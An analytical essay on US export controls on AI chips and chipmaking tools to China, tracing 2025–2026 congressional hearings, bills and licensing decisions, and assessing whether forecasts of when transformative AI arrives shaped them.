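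McGuire justified the controls by pointing to AI leadership, quantum computing, biotechnology and weapons. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2025), Huizenga spoke of an AI revolution that "may define the 21st century" and of the ordinary chips in phones, cars and drones.

Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025) covers the questions that followed, but it is a machine-written summary and therefore weak evidence. It lists questions about allied sales, the servicing of machines already in China and staffing at BIS. It also reports that the third witness, the former BIS official Kevin Wolf, warned members to define loopholes precisely and avoid needless harm to American industry. It does not mention AGI.

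China keeps the chipmaking tools it already has, so the lag that Mark Beall had described in June applies to tools too. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive would therefore have been relevant.

### An invented example with three arrival dates

An invented example with round numbers shows why the arrival date of transformative AI matters to the case for controls. Without controls, the United States in this example always has twice as much computing power as China. With controls, the lead stays at two to one for a year, because China can rely on chips it has already bought, and then rises to ten to one. At the end of year six, China matches American chips in quality and makes plenty of them, so the lead falls back to two to one.

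| Transformative AI arrives after | US lead on arrival without controls | US lead on arrival with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Three years | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Twelve years | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

If transformative AI arrives after three years, the controls make the American lead five times larger at that moment. American developers can then train bigger models, run more experiments and operate many more copies of the finished system. If those copies can do AI research, the lead might grow quickly. Chhabra's forecast therefore supports the controls if the date is right and a lead is unusually valuable when transformative AI arrives. If the benefits spread as slowly as Miller expects, a lead in year three matters about as much as a lead in year two or year four.

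If transformative AI arrives after twelve years, the controls do not increase the US lead at that point, so the case for them depends on what the United States gains before then. If the larger lead is worth $40 billion a year to American companies and the armed forces for the five years it lasts, the total gain would be $200 billion. Lost chip sales of $15 billion a year for six years would total $90 billion, leaving a net gain of $110 billion.

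But the controls may also have led China to match American chips sooner than it otherwise would. If each year China gains costs American companies another $30 billion, a three-year speedup reduces the net benefit of the controls to $20 billion, and a five-year speedup turns it into a $40 billion loss. In this calculation, whether the controls succeed depends on how China's chip industry responds, so it doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

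Most people are unsure when transformative AI will arrive, and their uncertainty can matter as much as a firm forecast. If having a tenfold lead on arrival, rather than a twofold one, were worth $1 trillion, then a 4 per cent chance of arrival between years one and six would be enough to cover the loss in the version that loses $40 billion. A senator could therefore reject Chhabra's forecast as too confident and still find that the possibility justified the controls. But the $1 trillion figure needs defending as much as the date does, because a large enough prize makes almost any policy look worthwhile at almost any probability.

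The real ratios may be even more sensitive to policy than the invented ones. California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's AI computing power in 2026 if it sold China no H200s. With H200 sales, the estimate fell to 1.3 to 4 times, or 2.1 to 6.7 times if American companies switched to Blackwell chips. On these figures, a decision to sell could remove most of the lead within about a year, long before Chinese chip production could.

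### If AGI comes too soon, or too late

If transformative AI arrives very soon, export controls may not have time to work. For example, a new rule on chipmaking tools would be nearly useless in the six-month case shown in the table.

The objection is weaker against chip controls that already exist. By December 2025 the main ones were three years old, so the slow first year was over. The immediate decision was whether to loosen them, and if they were loosened, newly sold chips could be running in Chinese data centres within months.

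Compute also matters after transformative AI arrives. In the six-month case, the controls still give the United States a ten-to-one lead from the end of the first year. A Chinese company that had copied or stolen the new system would have far fewer chips to run it on. Chhabra thought China could do especially well at this stage because, he wrote, its manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's and it had much more spare electricity. A shortage of chips would make those strengths harder to use.

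That reply fails if the first few months decide the outcome, for example because the leading system improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. Someone who expects that should probably worry more about model theft than about next year's chip shipments.

If transformative AI is far off, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to hurry. Allen accepted part of this argument. After the United States cut off ZTE in 2018, Chinese leaders pushed much harder for self-reliance. In 2019, the memory chipmaker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology, when no significant US controls applied to the company.

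Allen replied that wanting to replace American technology is different from being able to. China came to dominate solar panels and advanced rapidly in electric cars without American export controls provoking it. He thought the difficulty of the technology explained China's progress better than the controls did. In the invented example, his view implies that the controls speed China up only a little, which would put their value nearer to the $110 billion gain than to the $40 billion loss. This is a judgement, because nobody can observe how China would have progressed without the controls.

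He also asked senators to imagine selling China nuclear submarines. China would buy and copy them while still funding its own shipyards, so the sales would not make it dependent. The comparison suggests that Beijing would never settle for American chips. Mulvenon likewise wrote that the United States could not "addict" China to its technology. But submarines have no equivalent of the software and developer community that tie customers to Nvidia. Ball, who wanted tighter controls on tools, acknowledged that chip controls put this advantage at risk.

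Controls on chipmaking tools are another answer to the long-timeline objection, because they may delay China in catching up. If China in the example needed thirteen years instead of six, the American lead would still be ten to one when transformative AI arrived in year twelve. The estimate from ASML's chief executive makes such a delay conceivable, but it is not a prediction about chips, and SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips without ASML's best machines. Chhabra called chipmaking tools America's most durable leverage, partly because finished chips are easier to stockpile and smuggle. Allen considered the tool controls the most important of all. By June 2026 Ricketts was promoting the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten them, according to his office's *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race* (2026).

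Miller expected the gains from AI to come over many years, but his evidence for America's lead in compute covered only the next several years. For his argument to work, either the lead has to last longer or the early gains have to persist, perhaps because countries that build on American data centres find it hard to switch. Later figures are encouraging for his argument. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

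People who support controls should still disagree about what to accept for relaxing them if they expect transformative AI at different times. In the twelve-year version of the example, suspending the controls for one year in the middle would give up $40 billion of benefits and recover $15 billion of sales. A trade concession worth more than $25 billion would then be a good bargain, if we ignore that the chips would keep working after the suspension. In the three-year version, the same suspension could remove most of the American lead just as transformative AI arrived, and a deal over rare earths or tariffs would be very unlikely to make up for that.

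## The 2026 hearings on selling H200 chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. In the hearings on chips that followed, witnesses mostly stopped giving dates for transformative AI. Eight prepared statements from four hearings between January and July 2026 give no year for the arrival of AGI, ASI or powerful AI, although two witnesses suggested that some kind of threshold was near or on its way. Most of the argument was about what the Chinese military would do with the chips, how much they would reduce the American lead in compute, and how many had reached China.

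### The January hearing and the White House's defence

The House Foreign Affairs Committee heard three opponents of the sale on 14 January. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, ran the China programme at FDD. Jon Finer had held a similar post under President Biden. Oren Cass was chief economist of American Compass, a conservative think tank.

In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) compared the sale to giving China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. He wrote that H200s would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare, drones, biological weapons and much else, and would also help subsidised Chinese companies take customers from American ones "at precisely the moment when transformational capabilities are beginning to emerge". He made this near-term claim in an argument about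 market share, not weapons, and did not give a date or say what the capabilities were.

Pottinger also quoted two forecasts about who would be ahead. Lin Junyang, an AI scientist at Alibaba, thought there was at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because China was short of compute. Lin knows the shortage at first hand, but Chinese AI companies also have reason to complain about it, since they want subsidies and permission to buy foreign chips. The other forecast, by Chris McGuire, was that Huawei's best chips would fall further behind American ones by 2027.

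Finer based his case on the lead in compute and the economic and military power he expected to follow from it. In *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, Finer (2026) wrote that the controls came "not a moment too soon" given AI's rapid advance, a statement too general to count as a timeline claim. He also said the Biden administration had refused to discuss the controls in trade talks, and he urged Congress to keep to that position.

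Cass opened with two sentences on denying compute to adversaries, then said he had copied them from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He also argued that sending chips to China would leave fewer for American customers, since memory and chip packaging were scarce and Nvidia had repeatedly said it was sold out. This argument had been less prominent in 2025. It depends on a shortage, not on AGI, and would weaken once factories caught up with demand.

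Cass and Finer gave very different measures of the American lead. Cass cited estimates of a five-fold advantage in total computing capacity. According to MeriTalk, Finer said China could make only 1 to 3 per cent of the computing power that Western countries could, which implies a lead of at least thirty to one. Both could be roughly right, because China's total includes chips it has bought or smuggled, while Finer's figure covers only what it can make. A large sale of H200s would add to China's total without changing Finer's figure.

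The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, made the military argument before the witnesses spoke. He wanted Congress to review chip sales as it reviews sales of missiles and fighter jets, the idea behind his AI Overwatch Act. He also said that AI "works to improve other AI", so that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (*Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms Race*, 2026). An argument from timing depends on a temporary lead becoming permanent, and this could explain why that might happen. But Mast described it as something AI already did, and his only reference to the future was the Pentagon's view that AI would change war over the next decade.

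Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, shared Finer's objection to bargaining, saying that Trump had used export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, questioned Pottinger about China's use of AI in human rights abuses, according to his office's *Rep. Chris Smith (R-NJ) underscores China's weaponization of AI technology* (2026). These published comments cover only a small part of the hearing, and in them none of the three responded to Pottinger's remark about emerging capabilities.

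Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, defended the sale the same day before the House Science Committee. He called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and said that Nvidia's better Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off limits. The government would cap exports at half the volume sold to American customers, and Chinese companies could not use the chips in data centres abroad. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worried that the chips could be used for nuclear weapon design and military logistics. Kratsios replied that the Chinese "already have access to chips that can work on all these", The Star reported.

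That is a fair answer to part of the military argument, because a weapons laboratory that already has enough chips gains little from a few more. It is weaker on compute, because a Chinese AI company short of chips can use every shipment, and half of American purchases could be a very large number of chips. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, welcomed the sales anyway because he thought they would help keep American technology "the standard".

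### Rockets, theft and a threshold without a date

The Select Committee's hearing on 16 April was about how China acquires American AI, legally and otherwise. Of the eight statements, the one by Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, came closest to the argument Tarun Chhabra had made in December. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), he wrote that "a moment" was coming when AI systems would "begin to meaningfully accelerate their own improvement", and that the first country to get there would have "a compounding advantage that may never be closed". He gave this as the reason the gap in compute mattered so much.

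Alperovitch did not say when the moment would come, or even that it would come soon, so this is at most an undated near-term claim. The threshold is also hard to define, and AI that meets it would not necessarily be AGI. AI that makes programmers somewhat faster arguably accelerates its own improvement already, and being a few months behind at that stage would not be a disaster. If AI could do most of a laboratory's research by itself, the same few months might matter enormously.

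Alperovitch said that selling China advanced chips was the modern equivalent of "selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race". Nobody in 1962, he said, would have licensed America's best rocket technology to Moscow, or even its second best. By second best he presumably meant the H200, since Blackwell was already off limits. He opposed all licences for advanced AI chips.

The comparison suited a committee whose chairman, John Moolenaar, had called AI "the space race of the 21st century" at the hearing the previous June (House Select Committee on China, 2025). But by 1962 the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit on its own rockets, so it needed American rockets much less than China needs American chips. If anything, the case for refusing to sell chips is stronger than the case for refusing to sell rockets, provided that China cannot soon make good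 chips itself. Alperovitch also saw the risk that it might. China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, and only 9 per cent of it came from the United States, down from 23 per cent in 2016.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute focused on theft. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) cited Anthropic's report that Chinese developers had distilled its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. He also worried about theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without paying to train it. None of his recommendations would change which chips companies may sell to China.

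Mahmood touched on AGI twice. He noted that a congressional commission had proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it. He also praised *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, for foreseeing that security would matter and that China would be an adversary. He did not mention the essays' argument that AGI was plausible by 2027, for which they are at least as well known. The year he gave, 2030, is when American intelligence agencies think China hopes to dominate AI. Senator Coons had also cited a Chinese goal in December.

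Mahmood estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and thought distillation might explain why the gap was so steady, since independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution was less convinced. He wrote in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories were publishing real innovations, many of them ways of getting more out of limited compute. A steady gap is weak evidence for either view, because Chinese developers could also keep pace by reading American research and hiring good people.

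Chan also disputed the idea of a single race. He wrote that the goal of Chinese policymakers was "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI throughout the economy. By contrast, Raja Krishnamoorthi had said at the June 2025 hearing that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. Chan's statement is about Chinese policymakers' goals and does not deny that AGI is coming. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building it, and Beijing could change its priorities if an American company succeeded.

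Chan thought the chip controls had slowed China in the near term but might speed up its chip industry later. Chinese-made chips had 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. At the hearing he said that the controls "have bought us some time", according to New Kerala's *China's AI Chip Smuggling Threat Alarms US Lawmakers in Security Hearing*. In his statement he did not discuss what would happen during that time, although its value depends on this.

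Members were mostly interested in smuggling and theft. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), Moolenaar described how smugglers had allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels from real servers to fake ones. He called AI "a truly transformative technology", but his examples were changes already under way. Ro Khanna, now the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether distillation was the most significant threat. Chan answered that access to compute was "up there" too.

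André Carson asked whether China would be as careful as Anthropic with a model as powerful as Mythos, a new model that the company had withheld from the public because hackers could use it to find flaws in critical systems. Jill Tokuda, who had asked about superintelligence the previous June, worried about theft and about China having "no guardrails". These exchanges come from *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), a press release by the committee's Democrats, who chose what to include.

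Michael Rosen attended the hearing and described it for the American Enterprise Institute in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (2026). He quoted Alperovitch on the race and on compute but left out the threshold. In 2025, Export Compliance Daily had similarly left out Jack Clark's date.

### Feith's "historic opportunity"

David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June that the country faced a "historic opportunity" on three levels. The first was the AI industrial revolution, which he viewed on the scale of all human history. The second was a "hinge point" in the Trump administration's policy, brought on by Mythos and by news that vast quantities of advanced American technology had reached China. The third was a package of export control bills that senators could pass.

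Feith therefore had reasons to act in the summer of 2026 that did not depend on a forecast of AGI. The bills were ready, the smuggling cases were recent, and Mythos had made people pay attention. Such an opportunity ends when Congress moves on to other issues, regardless of what AI can do by then.

His only prediction about AI's abilities was that "Mythos-like" moments in biology were "likely ahead". Like Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast to senators, it was about one dangerous ability, not AGI, but unlike Amodei, he did not say how many years away it was.

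Feith also gave the fullest account of compute, citing estimates that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. China's position looked better when smuggled chips were counted. By another estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100s. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China had. If it is right, Chris Miller was probably wrong to discount smuggling in December, though the estimate's range is very wide.

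Feith said China had received no H200s as of April. He gave the administration only part of the credit, because some Chinese officials wanted their companies to buy from Huawei, and other officials may have been hoping to get Blackwells instead.

### What officials said about shipments and enforcement

Members kept asking how many H200s had been sold. On 24 February David Peters, who by then ran export enforcement at BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that none had been, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In April Howard Lutnick asked House appropriators for more enforcement money, saying that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

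By 14 July the answer had changed, and Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. The government had already approved about $10 billion in licences for the chip, according to the legislative news service Legis1, so shipments could still grow.

Kessler said that BIS had screened the buyers, refused some orders and made inspections a condition of sale. He did not say whether any inspection had taken place, and he did not rule out more sales, as Jack Burnham pointed out in FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026). Burnham argued that even a small number of chips could help the Chinese military directly. That is plausible for particular military projects, but a small number would hardly change the balance of compute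 between the United States and China.

Kessler's written statement in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) was about enforcement. It did not mention the H200 or discuss AI, although the hearing's full title included "the AI Arms Race". BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and its agents had more cases than they could handle. Kessler thought the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget he was defending would slightly more than double it, from 299 positions to 669.

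The sharpest exchange was about Blackwell chips. In May 2025 the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without formally replacing it, which seems to have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy the chips without a licence. A year later, BIS issued guidance saying the subsidiaries needed one. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why the guidance let Chinese companies keep chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said companies without a licence should report themselves. Huizenga called this "a frickin' circle that you talk in", Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

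Meeks complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Young Kim, a California Republican, asked whether Chinese companies could get American-designed chips through overseas subsidiaries of chip factories (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, asked about whistleblower protection, according to her office's *Johnson in Committee* (2026). Two weeks later, Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick and Kessler about reports that BIS had stopped issuing licences on time (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

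These questions were all about whether BIS was doing its job. A member who expected powerful AI by early 2027 might also have asked how many of the approved H200s would arrive before then, but no such question appears in these accounts of the hearing.

### Why the dates disappeared

| Reason for controls | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Mulvenon: the Chinese military was designing American chips into its command systems | Pottinger: H200s would help with nuclear weapons, drones and cyberwarfare |
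| Share of compute | Miller: China's capacity to make advanced chips was under 5 per cent of the West's | Feith: Huawei would make 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States |
| Theft of models | Chhabra: consider restricting Chinese companies' access to leading models | Mahmood: create a task force against distillation and set security standards for AI companies |
| Arrival of transformative AI | Clark: late 2026 or early 2027; Chhabra: before January 2029 | No dates; Pottinger: capabilities "beginning to emerge"; Alperovitch: a threshold is coming |

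The simplest explanation for the missing dates is the choice of witnesses. Clark and Chhabra both worked for Anthropic, while none of the eight people whose statements are discussed here worked for an AI company. Mark Beall and Thomas Mahnken, the outside experts who testified alongside Clark in June 2025, had not offered dates of their own either.

Opponents could also criticise the sale without predicting anything about AI. In 2025 Clark and Chhabra were partly arguing about what chips might do in Chinese data centres a year or two later. By 2026 critics could object to the chip the government had named, the cap it had set and the buyers it had approved.

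Mythos may also have mattered. Carson and Feith could point to an existing model that its maker considered too dangerous to release, which is easier to defend before a committee than a forecast. However, such a model supports a different argument than a forecast does. It gives Congress a good reason to keep dangerous models out of hostile hands, but no basis for judging how long the American lead in chips needs to last.

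## What part the argument played in confirmations, bills and licensing decisions

When members of Congress and officials explained their decisions on chips between 2024 and 2026, they talked about smuggling, the Chinese military, DeepSeek, trade and money for the Treasury. None of the explanations discussed here gives an expected date for transformative AI as a reason for a confirmation vote, a bill or an export licence. Every decision with enough evidence to grade is therefore graded "absent", the lowest of the four grades. Seth Moulton's remark about Jack Clark's forecast is graded "mentioned", but the decision was a vote on state AI laws.

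### The confirmation votes

The Senate confirmed Howard Lutnick as Commerce Secretary by 51 votes to 45 in February 2025. On 13 March it confirmed Jeffrey Kessler to run BIS by 54 to 45, according to Congress.wiki's *Jeffrey Kessler, Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security*. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least one senator from outside the party voted for Kessler, though the vote count doesn't show why.

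The Senate Banking Committee approved two of Kessler's deputies, Landon Heid on 6 May and David Peters on 23 July, each by 13 to 11 along party lines. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised Heid for refusing to rule out lifting export controls aimed at Russia's war effort, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls*. Her objection to Peters concerned AI chips. The administration had just made AI deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and she asked him whether they needed strong safeguards to stop chips from reaching China. He replied that this was a job for the other half of BIS, which Heid would run. Warren called Peters "woefully unprepared for this role", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement*.

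Warren had been pressing for action on smuggling since February for reasons unrelated to AGI, and in these reports she did not mention AGI. The committee also divided exactly by party, which leaves very little of the split to be explained by members' forecasts. Still, someone who expected AGI by 2027 would worry more about chips leaking through the Gulf than someone who expected it in 2050.

Heid came closest to an argument about pace, writing that the United States had been "too slow to respond to changing technology trends" and that BIS should update its controls frequently. He also wanted to keep China from getting advanced American AI, whether "through direct imports or remotely". None of these positions requires a view on when AI will match human experts.

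Senators got more informative answers from nominees when they asked questions whose answers could be checked. Peters wrote "Yes" when asked whether Huawei and SMIC had broken US law by making 7-nanometre chips with American technology. Kessler had declined to say yes or no to a similar question in March.

Senators later used Lutnick's statements at his confirmation hearing to press him on export controls. Five days after the hearing, Warren and Josh Hawley sent him a letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. They quoted his tough remarks about technology controls and listed the measures they thought those remarks required, including limits on the H20. In December 2025, senators again quoted his confirmation pledge to him. Lutnick had made no promise about AGI that they could quote. Ted Budd, the only senator to raise AGI, had not asked him for a commitment on exports.

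All four confirmations are graded "absent". The evidence is weakest for Lutnick and Kessler, because a senator may have explained a vote in a floor speech or a letter to constituents. Senators asked so little about AGI that it is unlikely to have determined the outcome of either vote.

### What happened to the bills

Congress had not passed any of these bills into law by 5 December 2026, although three were close.

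| Bill | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act (2024) | Give BIS clearer power to restrict exports of AI models, not only chips | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defence bill, then dropped |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Agreed for the 2026 defence bill |
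| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Agreed for the 2026 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking tools, after giving allies 150 days to align their own rules | Agreed for the 2026 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that customers rent over the internet | Before the Senate in June 2026; the AI Overwatch Act now covers part of the same ground |
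| AGI Safety Act | Require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people | In preparation in June 2025; no committee vote known |

The GAIN AI Act was the first bill to come close to becoming law. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, which passed by 77 to 20 on 9 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *US SB2296*. Supporters mainly argued that chips were scarce. Mondaq summarised their case as being that every advanced chip sold abroad is one that cannot speed up American research and growth. Opponents doubted that American buyers faced a shortage and feared that strict controls would send friendly countries to Chinese suppliers. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the vote a win for "economic competitiveness and national security" in Washington Technology's *AI export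 control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

Clark had sent the House Select Committee his written argument about the 2026-2027 window a month before that vote. It would have fit the case for the bill well, but in these accounts the bill's supporters did not use it.

The House version of the defence bill had no matching provision, and the final version left the GAIN AI Act out. Nvidia had lobbied to remove the act, with White House support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The lobbying is enough to explain why the act failed, and nobody involved is reported to have said that it was unnecessary because AGI was far away.

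### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, shortly after President Trump approved the H200 for export. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), he said Congress should oversee sales of advanced chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales". The committee voted on the bill on 21 January 2026. A week earlier, Matt Pottinger had warned the committee about selling chips just as "transformational capabilities" were starting to emerge.

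The members quoted afterwards gave other reasons. Mast said the bill would keep chips away from "Chinese commie spies" (Ripon Advance, *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast’s AI OVERWATCH Act*). He also accused Alibaba and Tencent, two of the most likely buyers, of being military companies (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). John Moolenaar, a cosponsor, called advanced chips "foundational to economic growth and military power" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, 2026). The advocacy group FDD Action urged members to vote for the bill and said the chips had both civilian and military uses (*Action Alert*, 2026).

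The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The two opponents were Rich McCormick, who had welcomed the H200 sales a week earlier, and Andy Barr, who in 2024 had objected when the Biden administration traded away an export restriction. The White House opposed the bill, and some of Trump's most loyal supporters saw it as an attack on the president's authority, according to Mollenkamp's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Nearly all the committee's Republicans voted for the bill even though they had a good political reason to oppose it.

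The committee's Democrats supported the bill once an amendment added a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove. By December the ban had shrunk to at least 18 months, and the bill included new language on Chinese companies that remotely use chips in foreign data centres.

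The change in the ban's length from 24 months to 18 looks more like ordinary bargaining than the influence of a forecast. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, the same month in which the thirty-month restriction in the SAFE Chips Act would have ended. Tarun Chhabra's forecast ran to January 2029, so a ban that might end seven months earlier would be an odd choice for sponsors working from it.

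### The Chip Security Act and the 2026 defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 with no recorded opposition. *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, reports a 42 to 0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote.

Prosecutors had given the bill new urgency the week before by indicting a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server maker and Nvidia customer. They alleged a $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Feith told senators it would be the largest export-control case in American history. The day before the vote, the Justice Department announced another case, an alleged plot to send China 600 restricted chips worth $170 million. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*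 used that second case to argue for the bill. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast pointed to smuggling and to the wars in Iran and Ukraine.

Outside Congress, Rehman (2026) applied a timeline to this bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She complained that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips, and that some of the bill's deadlines were longer than she expected AI to take. She noted that an earlier version had shorter deadlines and suspected that the semiconductor industry was responsible for the change. She also said that she had no legal experience and had not researched the bill deeply.

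Her point about the deadline still holds. If the bill became law in December 2026, the one-year limit would run to December 2027, well after the date for powerful AI that Clark had given the Select Committee. A member who believed Clark would have wanted a much shorter deadline, or at least a temporary measure for the first few months. The deadlines are maximums, as Rehman acknowledged, so the department could act sooner. But the limit got longer during drafting, which suggests that nobody who controlled the text cared enough about a 2027 forecast to prevent the change.

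A July 2026 news report, reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026), said the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts would go into the Senate's defence bill. They were top priorities for members of both parties who wanted to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this was the three Acts' best chance of becoming law. Negotiators later softened the MATCH Act, replacing an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission first.

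Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose agreement they needed. He first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), shortly before his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had briefly lost his job in November over an undisclosed relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. He admitted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and denied sharing sensitive information, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

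Several lawmakers had said in November that Huang's return to Nvidia made tighter controls more urgent, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. They linked a specific event to a specific decision, which is the kind of evidence required for a grade of "relied on by a decision-maker". The scandal can't be the reason the bills got into the defence package in July, but it may have helped keep them there.

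Scott and Warren opened the December hearing with statements reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott spoke of a "race to control machine intelligence" and said it would have a winner. That implies an end point, but he did not say what it was or when anyone would reach it. Warren said she wanted to rein in the unlimited development of AI, but she set this aside because, whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

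Her reasoning suggests why sponsors might avoid timeline claims even if they believe them. Forty-two members of a committee can agree that China's army should not have the best American chips, even though they would not agree on when AGI will arrive. A sponsor who made the bill depend on a date would lose the votes of members who found the date implausible. The claim could also backfire with members who worry that AI is moving too fast in the United States.

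All three bills in the defence package are graded "absent", and so is the GAIN AI Act.

The other bills in the table are harder to grade. Mark Beall recommended the Remote Access Security Act to the Select Committee in June 2025 without tying it to his remarks about superintelligence, and Feith later argued for it on the grounds that renting chips lets China get around the controls. The bill's grade of "absent" rests on rather little evidence. House Foreign Affairs approved the ENFORCE Act in May 2024, and members were still citing it as a possible remedy in January 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *House Foreign Affairs hearing* (2026), a machine-written summary that gets Mast's first name wrong. Grading the act would require the record of the 2024 committee meeting. Raja Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act does not deal with chips, and Congress made no decision on it to grade.

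### The H20 and H200

When the administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government had cited a risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Warren and Hawley had asked for the restriction in a February letter. They argued that computing power for running AI models was at least as important as computing power for training them, so the supply of H20s would determine how fast China could put AI to work in its military and its surveillance system. Their argument was not about how soon AI would reach human level.

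The senators also wrote in the letter that industry lobbying had held up the rule against the H800 for more than a year while Chinese companies stockpiled chips. The damage they described, DeepSeek's R1, had already happened, so they didn't need a forecast, and they didn't add that a lost year would matter even more if AGI was close.

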